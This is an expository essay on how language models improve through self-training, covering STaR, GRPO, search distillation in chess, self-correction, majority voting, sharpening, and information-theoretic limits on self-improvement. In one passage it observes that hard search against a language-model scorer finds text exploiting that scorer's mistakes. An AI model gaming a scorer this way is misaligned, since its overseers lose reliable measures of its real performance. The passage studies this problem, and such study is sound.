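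Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*), which has a model write out its reasoning and adds that reasoning to the training set if the final answer is right. They found that with this loop alone, the model eventually stops solving new problems, because a problem it never solves adds nothing to the training set. So when the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint. For example, one question asks where you put grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, it is added to the training set without the hint.

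GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, initially solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions. After 16 rounds of STaR, it solved 89.5% of additions with up to five digits. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

The hint changes the distribution from which the model samples. In the five-answer example, if the answer key lists E, putting E in the prompt may make reasoning that leads to E quite likely. The method can therefore use the answer key to train on answers that ordinary sampling would never find. But the model may work backwards from the hint to a poor justification. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer cannot catch.

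Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), trains on failures directly. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and each receives a reward r. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token in the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty keep the model from drifting too far. DeepSeek took its rewards from a trained scoring model, while RLVR gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

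Suppose the base model in the example writes ten answers and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so A is +3 for the correct answer and −0.33 for each wrong one. C and D earn the same value of A when they appear, but C appears nine times as often and so gets most of the reinforcement. If all ten answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, A is zero for every answer, and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards can therefore learn from failures only when the same group also contains a success. On a problem where E was the only correct answer, it would make no progress, and neither would the plain filter.

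GRPO raised DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. In a test on a smaller model, it also beat a method that kept sampling from the latest model but trained only on correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this advantage to GRPO's positive and negative updates of different sizes. However, in that test GRPO scored answers with the trained scoring model, while the other method simply checked the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalising failures.

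### Copying another program's search

A network can also learn to imitate a search run by a different program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move and the program plays the one with the highest rating, without looking any further ahead.

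This is distillation with a search engine as the teacher. Against human players in fast online games, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, with ratings that are not comparable to that figure:

| Player | Source of the training target | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's evaluations | 2299 | – |
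| AlphaZero | its own search and games | 1777 (moves), 1992 (values) | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | its own search and games | 2292 (moves), 2418 (values) | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the evaluations | – | – | 2711 |

AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles. Each can play without search by using either its predicted move probabilities or its predicted values.

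The student finished 412 points below its teacher, which is consistent with the ceiling argument. Some of that gap may come from how the student was trained. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that such a network, trained with a different loss, matched AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move on chess puzzles. But even a perfect copy would only match Stockfish, because training the student doesn't improve Stockfish. In Leela, a better network improves the search, which then gives the network a better training target.

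Without search, the student and Leela's move predictor were almost equally strong, at 2299 and 2292. The networks differ in size, design and input, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it shows that copying another program's search and copying one's own can produce about the same playing strength.

### Where the target comes from

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes AlphaGo Zero's training in terms that apply well beyond games. Amplification means calling a model many times to reach a better decision than one call would give. AlphaGo Zero does this with tree search, but the amplifier could also be a procedure that splits a question into parts and has the model answer each one. The model then learns to make the better decision in a single call, which Christiano calls distillation. As the model improves, so does the amplified version, and the model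 "chases this moving target".

The search loop therefore contains a copying step. Singh and colleagues use the term "policy distillation" for the second half of expert iteration. Their own method fine-tunes on filtered answers by lowering the forward KL from the filtered distribution to the model, which is the same objective as training on a teacher's text. Anthony and colleagues observe that a version of expert iteration without the step that improves the expert is simply DAgger, an established algorithm for imitating a fixed expert. (GRPO has no separate copying step, because it turns the scores directly into an update.)

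Distillation and self-training differ mainly in where the training target comes from. Without a teacher, the search loop has only the model's own candidates and the score, so any improvement has to come from the computation spent generating candidates and the information in the score. A mention of "distillation" in a training report is not enough to establish whether a stronger model was involved.

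Singh and colleagues trained a smaller PaLM 2 model either on its own correct solutions or on correct solutions from a larger PaLM 2 model. It improved more with the larger model's solutions. They think this was because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

### What Go supplies

A comment on the essay *Planning in LLMs* argues that the most important question about any such loop is where the improvement comes from. AlphaZero searches a perfect simulator, and the tree of possible games contains everything there is to know about Go, so computation alone can keep producing new and accurate information. A language model that trains on its own longer deliberations only learns to reach its best existing answer faster, and learns nothing new about the world. A verifier changes this somewhat, because each test result or comparison with an answer key gives the model information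 it did not have.

Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaGo Zero the legal moves at every turn, an exact method for scoring a finished game, and the complete rules, which let it work out the position after any sequence of moves. Each of these removes a difficulty that language models face.

In self-play, every game has a winner, even when both players move at random, so training has a signal from the start. The program also always has an opponent of its own strength. A language model may fail all 64 attempts at a problem far beyond its ability and receive no signal. It also can't start from random parameters, because its first outputs would be gibberish and none would be worth selecting. It first needs pretraining on human text, enough that some of its attempts succeed.

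A Go board has 361 points, so a search can consider every legal move. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's probabilities during training so that the search may try any of them. Anthony and colleagues' search tries every available move at least once, which keeps the apprentice from ruling any out completely. There are far too many possible proofs or programs to try each one, so a language model searches mostly among continuations to which it already assigns high probability.

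A Go program can also score unfinished games reliably, because it can play millions of positions through to a definite result and learn from the outcomes. But in mathematics, a wrong step can still lead to the right answer, and a sound approach can fail because of a late slip. *DeepSeekMath* found that scoring each step of a solution worked better than scoring only the result, but such scores are hard to get right. It notes that about 20% of the marks are wrong even in PRM800K, a set of solutions that people carefully marked step by step.

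Programming problems with tests and mathematics problems with known answers have a usable final score, so they share some of Go's advantages. An essay or a policy recommendation has no rule that determines whether it succeeded. If another language model scores it, a hard enough search will find text that exploits that model's mistakes.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different approach for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. It builds the training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones. The quality of that signal depends on how well the problem divides into parts and how accurately the model solves each one. In Go, the result of the game would eventually expose a bad division or a wrong solution, but an open-ended question may have no such test.

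## Reflection: a model that criticises and revises its own answers

In reflection, a model writes an answer, criticises it and writes a revised version, sometimes for several rounds. Because the model judges its own answer, it can do this even when an open-ended question has no answer key or test.

How much reflection can achieve depends on whether the model gets new information between drafts. A coding agent that reads the error message from a failed test learns something new about its program, while a model that only rereads its own answer does not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that asking a second copy of the model for a critique doesn't help with this unless that copy has access to an independent observation.

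The best current models revise almost perfectly when they get exact feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%. Using feedback is a skill in itself, since on the word-count tasks Llama 3.1 8B beat three other small models by 42 to 77 percentage points even when they all started from the same drafts.

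### Early methods and the 2023 finding

Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods from 2023, popularised this loop. In Self-Refine, one model writes an answer, gives itself feedback and revises, without any training. In Reflexion, the model evaluates its attempt, describes in words what went wrong and tries again with that description in its prompt.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such methods work without outside help, a setting it called intrinsic self-correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, often because it replaced a correct option with a wrong one that also seemed relevant.

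The earlier gains came largely from how researchers had run the tests. In the evaluations of Reflexion and a similar method, the program stopped revision as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA under that rule, but a model can gain a lot on multiple-choice questions just by trying another option whenever the first is wrong. In one of Self-Refine's writing tasks, the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original prompt, first attempts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

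### Self-correction in 2026

Newer models can correct themselves unaided, mainly on problems where they can check an answer directly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes SAT, a logic task in which the model sets variables to true or false so that a formula comes out true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but made 9.3% wrong that had been right, a net gain of about one point. The paper compared revision only with a single first attempt, so its results don't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

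Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. It had started at only 17.4%, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. A model with the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 90% would lose about 14 points, because it has far more right answers to spoil. Across 29 open-weight models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

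Models trained to reason at length reread their work before answering, but *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the reflections in eight such models only confirmed an answer they had already reached, and that usually fewer than 2% corrected one. Adding a separate revision step can lower accuracy. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine on five puzzle and mathematics tasks, and average accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose to 78% and 72% when the models first restated the problem as a structured template instead of criticising their answer.

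One explanation is that a model revising without outside information is just sampling another answer. The results in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, four of five models did no better by revising than by answering afresh, and the fifth did slightly worse. Most of these models date from 2024, though Tao and colleagues report similar results for GPT-5.2. But the people in the same experiment received no outside information either, and their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, so a lack of new information can't fully explain why the models failed to improve.

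### The generation–verification gap

A second look adds computation even when it adds no information, and that can be enough if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. Let f be the model and J(f) the average quality of its answers, which is simply its accuracy if a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model also grades each of its answers, and a rule w converts the grade into a weight. For example, w might be 1 for a grade of at least 8 out of 10 and 0 otherwise. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

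f_w(y | x) = f(y | x) · w(x, y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The generation–verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

This is the filtering rule used in search, but with the model's own judgement instead of a reliable verifier. Suppose the base model in the five-answer example accepts 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of all its answers, 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 are correct and accepted, and 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18 are wrong and accepted. Accuracy therefore rises from 0.10 among all answers to 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31 among accepted ones, a gap of 0.21. The gap is zero if the model accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often.

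Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the most that was possible. In the example, this is 0.21 / 0.90, or about 0.23. They measured both gaps on models without instruction tuning, drawing 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any way of asking for a grade, although they solved some of the problems. With the more stable grading methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining. (A stronger model's grades widen the gap further.)

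The gap depends as much on the task as on the model. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points for three Qwen-2 models.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

On trivia questions, the gap is nearly zero for models of every size. A model that never learned a fact can't check an answer that depends on it, and thinking for longer doesn't help. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers, even though checking a completed grid seems easy. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku, so the task required general reasoning that smaller models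 lacked. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size at which a gap appears has probably changed since.

Training on the reweighted answers shrinks the gap. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, possibly because the models rejected rare correct answers that they could not verify.

### The model's own likelihood as a score

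The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model can't create new information by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-improvement is still possible because a model contains "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling does not bring out. They call extracting this knowledge sharpening, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that already score well by its own measure.

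The simplest such measure is the probability that the model gives to a whole text:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

A model may need training to produce the text to which it already assigns the highest probability, because that text can be hard to find. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. After X come ten equally likely endings, so each complete text has a probability of 0.06. After Y, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that text has a probability of 0.36. A program that picks the likeliest token at each step starts with X and misses the likeliest text. Computing the probability of a finished text is easy, but no known method finds the likeliest text efficiently in the worst case.

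Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from a model and kept the most likely one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then built some of the improvement into the model. Good answers must be common enough to appear among the samples, but the researchers also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can relax this requirement.

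In the reinforcement learning version, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best possible result is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 1, this squares the probability of each whole text and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 does the same to the probabilities of single tokens. If each of the five answers were a single text, sharpening would therefore favour the wrong answer A even more. Likelihood is a useful score only where likelier texts are more often right, as they were for the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH.

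### Majority voting as a score

Majority voting scores the final answer rather than the text. The model answers the same question many times, and every attempt that ends in the most common answer gets a score of 1. An answer reached by several different derivations can therefore win even if each derivation is unlikely on its own. In the 2023 experiments, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time on GSM8K, and a majority vote among nine answers was right 88.2% of the time. A debate between copies of the model, also with nine responses in total, reached 83.0%.

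In the five-answer example, the vote fails because the most common answer, A, is wrong. A scores 1, and the correct answers C and D score 0. Training on this score pushes the model's accuracy from 0.10 towards zero, and drawing more samples makes the wrong result more certain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with two possible answers, a large enough vote is right when the model's chance of a correct attempt is above one half and wrong when it is below. With more than two, a correct answer can win with a smaller share if the mistakes are spread across the other answers.

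*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. A small majority gives some warning of an error, since *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the top answer's chance of being right drops almost linearly as its number of votes falls. Training on majority answers can remove that warning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more likely, so it gets more votes in the next round. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) observed this effect in a model that reads charts. On kinds of chart where the majority was already wrong, training the model on its own votes made it hold more firmly to the wrong answer.

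He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that methods based on voting or confidence scores all sharpen the model's initial distribution. In their experiments, performance rose and then collapsed with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

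The five-answer example makes voting look worse than it is in practice because it considers only one prompt. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a training step combines hundreds of prompts and changes parameters that all of them share. In the models they measured, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. If the wrong votes on different prompts have nothing in common, their effects largely cancel, while the correct votes push the parameters in a shared direction. In one batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

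Mistakes don't cancel out if they follow a pattern. Wilson and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, while reversing the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Even without such a pattern, the model trained on true labels performed better. Voting is therefore a reasonable substitute for an answer key when a model's mistakes are scattered, but it won't correct a misconception that affects many questions.

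### Training on self-checked answers

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained models on answers that had passed the models' own checks. Despite the name, the method is self-training, with no separate teacher. It starts from questions without answers and has three steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each question.
2. The same model checks each solution in three ways. It reconstructs the question from the solution and compares it with the original, then checks the facts and logic, and finally judges whether the solution is correct. Each check runs five times, and a solution has to pass every time.
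3. Fine-tuning on the accepted solutions produces the new model.

Filtering made the difference in programming. Training Qwen3-4B on its unfiltered solutions lowered its scores on two sets of coding problems that Lee and Liang had held back for testing. Training on solutions that passed the checks raised them from 45.1% to 49.0% and from 37.5% to 41.9%. The checks did not have to be perfect, only good enough to leave a higher share of useful solutions than before. (An earlier method, Simple Self-Distillation, did improve code generation with unfiltered outputs, so the harm is not universal.)

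Mathematics improved more. Qwen3-4B rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026, and the average gain on two competitions was 8.4 points. A single question about correctness, asked the same number of times, raised the average by 4.9 points. Applying the three checks at test time, without any training, reached 68.0% on AIME 2026 but needed up to 168 model calls per problem, compared with one for the trained model. The smallest model gained less, as in Song and colleagues' measurements, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell slightly.

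Lee and Liang achieved these gains without known answers to the training questions, but they used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of each model to keep. They also warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

### Training revision into the first answer

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used revision as the source of the training target. The method needs the correct final answers to tell the model whether its first attempt was right and to select successful revisions, but it doesn't need worked solutions.

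In the first phase, the model attempts a problem and then continues from a short phrase that prompts it to start over if the attempt was wrong, or to rephrase the solution if it was right. He, Kaur and colleagues kept 6,000 examples in which the second version was correct. They fine-tuned the model both to write the revision when shown the first attempt and to produce the whole sequence, including any mistakes, from the question alone. This taught the model to revise but also made its answers very long.

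The second phase is on-policy distillation with a frozen copy of the same model, the reviser, as the teacher. The student writes an answer y to a problem x. The reviser receives the problem, the complete answer and the phrase v that indicates whether it was right. It then gives its own next-token probabilities at each position, and training lowers

loss = Σₙ KL( π_student(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ∥ π_reviser(· | x, y, v, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

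This turns a single verdict on the whole answer into a separate signal for every token. For wrong answers, most of the divergence fell on a small share of the tokens. In one example, the divergence from the reviser was largest on the tokens of a faulty symmetry argument.

The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks. Every method used the same 15,000 training questions.

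| Training method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Self-Distillation Zero, first phase | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Self-Distillation Zero, both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

GRPO ran for only one pass through the questions, to match the other methods' budget, and might have improved with more. On AIME 2024 problems, telling the original Qwen model whether its first attempt was right and letting it revise added 1.1 points. This gain rose to 5.0 points after the first phase and 5.3 after the second. The second phase also halved the length of the answers, as the model began to avoid mistakes it had previously made and then corrected. Skipping the first phase left almost no improvement, so the original model revised too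 poorly to serve as a teacher.

He, Kaur and colleagues have not extended the method to models that produce long chains of reasoning, in which a false start may be useful exploration rather than an error. They report that pass@8 rose substantially and take this as a sign that the method does more than sharpen. Eight attempts are too few to establish that, since Song and colleagues saw pass@k rise at small k while it fell at large k.

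## What it means to add a capability

Whether a method does more than sharpen, as He, Kaur and colleagues believe theirs does, depends on what counts as a new capability. There are at least four ways to define one. Compared with the base model, the trained model might

- give some probability to an output that had none (possibility),
- solve a problem that the base model doesn't solve in k attempts (expansion),
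- succeed more often on a single attempt (reliability), or
- need less computation for each success (cost).

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same training run. Suppose training on many prompts raises the probability of D in the five-answer example from 0.01 to 0.50, and that of E from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The table shows the result for each answer separately, as if it were the only correct one.

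| Definition | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Not new: it already had a probability of 0.01 | Not new: it already had a probability of one in a billion |
| Expansion, k = 10 | New: the chance of a success rises from 10% to 99.9% | Not new: the chance is still only 1% after training |
| Expansion, k = 1,000 | Not new: the base model already succeeds more than 99.9% of the time | New: the chance rises from one in a million to 63% |
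| Reliability | Up 49 points | Up 0.1 points |
| Cost | From 100 attempts per success to 2 | From a billion attempts per success to 1,000 |

Raising k from 10 to 1,000 changes whether each answer counts as new. With ten billion attempts, the base model would almost certainly find both, so neither would count as new. A claim of expansion therefore means little without a value of k.

Expansion can also count a trivial change as a new capability. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, notes that attempts often fail because the model calls a tool incorrectly or forgets to put its answer in the box the grader checks. A base model that solves a problem but never uses the box fails all thousand attempts, so brief training on formatting would count as adding a mathematical ability.

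Reliability on E barely changes, and most benchmarks would miss the difference, although finding E now takes a millionth of the computation. Measuring computation per success captures this change, but it also counts much weaker changes as added capabilities. For example, Self-Distillation Zero's second phase halved the length of answers, which by itself would halve the computation per success even if accuracy had stayed the same. The computation used for training also has to be recovered through later savings. If training used as much computation as a million attempts, it would break even on D after about 10,200 successes and on E with the first one.

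### The typewriter and the proof checker

The possibility definition has a more basic problem. As with E, a language model gives every text some probability above zero, so no training run can make a strictly impossible output possible.

A typewriter could strike keys at random and send the results to a program that prints only valid proofs. This machine could print any proof that fits on the paper and would never print a wrong one, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. With 50 keys, it would need about 10³⁴ attempts on average to type a particular 20-character proof. At a billion attempts a second, that would take 300 quadrillion years.

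Now suppose someone trained the typewriter until it wrote proofs as well as a professional mathematician. By the possibility definition, it would have gained nothing, since it could already type every one of those proofs. Its skill would lie entirely in how it distributed probability among the texts it could already type. A training method that only makes existing outputs likelier can therefore still add a capability, depending on how much likelier it makes them.

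The size of the change in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Raising D from 0.01 to 0.50 is a change of 5.6 bits, and raising E from one in a billion to one in a thousand is a change of 19.9 bits. Giving the typewriter an even chance of typing that 20-character proof would be a change of about 112 bits.

### The argument from information

A more serious case against self-training comes from information theory:

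1. Without a teacher, a model trains only on its own outputs, which are a function of the model, its prompts and some random numbers.
2. Processing data cannot create information about the world.
3. The outputs therefore contain no information about the world that was not already in the model or the prompts.
4. Training on them can only rearrange what is already there.
5. Rearranging what is already there does not add a capability, so self-training does not add one.

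The second premise is the data-processing inequality from the discussion of reflection. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it for a source W, data X that comes from W, and anything Y that someone computes from X:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Finzi and his co-authors point out that this argument seems to make synthetic data worthless. It also seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since everything it knew came from a short set of rules and a short training program. AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level, so the argument must be flawed.

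### What a verifier brings in

The first premise describes a model that trains on everything it writes. A verifier adds information from outside, although it arrives slowly. If an attempt passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail check supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when p is one half. For the base model in the five-answer example, with p at 0.10, each check supplies 0.47 bits. On a problem where only E is correct, each check supplies about 0.00000003 bits, because the result is almost always the failure that anyone would have predicted.

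Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses the maximum of one bit per attempt to estimate how much a training run can absorb. A run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, so it received at most 5.3 million bits. For pretraining, Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage capacity for each of its roughly ten trillion training tokens, or some 30 trillion bits in total. That is nearly six million times the figure for R1-Zero. Capacity is only a loose guide to what a model has learned, but the gap is so large that pretraining would still provide far more information even if the estimate were well off.

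Each attempt also takes more computation. In *Bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel calculates the information gained per unit of computation by multiplying the number of samples per unit by the bits per sample. Reinforcement learning yields few samples per unit because the model has to write tens of thousands of tokens to earn a single reward, and few bits per sample because that reward carries little information for most of training.

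One experiment suggests that a model can need very little new information to do well at mathematics. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the model reached 91% on GSM8K. The update was 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is far too little to store what a course in arithmetic teaches, so almost all of the ability must already have been in the model. This may be truer of Qwen models than of others. Thinking Machines avoided them in its main experiments because their pretraining had included data that improves mathematics.

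A small amount of information can make a large difference to what a model does, even though these figures seem to support the sceptics. Raising the probability of E from one in a billion to certainty takes only about 30 bits, but the difficulty is obtaining them. If each check of a final answer supplies 0.00000003 bits, collecting 30 bits takes about a billion checks, and a simple search for E would need about as many attempts. Checking every step, as in the derivation with thirty forks, is much faster because each check can supply a full bit.

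Beren argues that reinforcement learning works because the few bits of information it provides all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to it. On this view, reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, but only if the base model is already within a few bits of the desired behaviour, so it could not teach a model language from scratch. Beren labels the essay speculative, and one of its supporting claims is weak. Beren reports that fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies a signal on every token. But in He, Kaur and colleagues' comparison, where reinforcement learning ran only briefly, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers did slightly better. The extra signal also comes from the model itself, which wrote those tokens.

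### Making information usable

The second premise is a theorem, so the reply to it concerns what "information" means. Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that observer with a limited set V of predictors:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

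A predictor's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the true Y. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach after seeing X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

Their example is an intercepted message in a code that anyone with enough computing power could break. An observer with unlimited computing power learns as much from the coded text as from the plain text, but a reader with ordinary resources learns almost nothing until someone decodes it. Decoding is pure computation, so processing can increase usable information, though it cannot increase mutual information.

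The rules of Go are similar to the coded message. They determine the best move in every position, but no real computer can work out those moves directly from the rules. AlphaGo Zero's searches recovered part of that information.

Finzi and colleagues developed a measure of how much a limited observer can learn from a dataset X. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they look for the one that minimises

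length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

For the best program, the first term is the "epiplexity" of the data, the structure that the observer can learn. The second is the randomness that remains. Random digits have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than guessing. An endlessly repeated pattern also has little, because a very short program describes it. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data and measure the area under its loss curve above the final loss.

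Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation alone can create such structure. They took rows of 64 random cells, each 0 or 1, and applied a fixed rule 48 times. The rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models were then trained to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, they soon predicted it perfectly, and the data had little epiplexity. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the results were effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and the data had a lot of epiplexity. The three programs were almost identical and used the same amount of computation, so processing can produce something worth learning, but how much it produces depends mostly on the process.

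The same is true when models write the data. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured epiplexity in a loop where one model sets problems and another solves them. Stronger setters generally produced more learnable data, but strengthening the setter without also developing the solver could reduce the amount. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trained a generator to maximise epiplexity. Text from the generator improved a model's average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, without any outside verifier. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) pretrained models entirely on self-play data. These models became better at predicting natural data they had never seen, presumably because the two kinds of data share some patterns.

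Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task. None of this helps with facts that the model's rules and training text don't determine, such as trivia it never learned. The second premise holds in full for such facts.

### Five steps in a row

The final premise, that rearranging what a model already has adds no capability, is hardest to defend when a task has several steps. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

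Whether training added a capability or only strengthened old ones depends on the size of the unit we count. This is sharpening if we count steps, because the model already took each step correctly one time in ten. But it is expansion if we count whole problems, because with a thousand attempts the base model has a 1% chance of solving the problem, while the trained model is almost certain to.

A model that practised only on the full problem would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, so nearly every group of 64 attempts would contain only failures. If the training set also includes problems that need just one of the steps, the model succeeds on those about once in ten attempts. It can then learn to do each step reliably before it ever solves the full problem.

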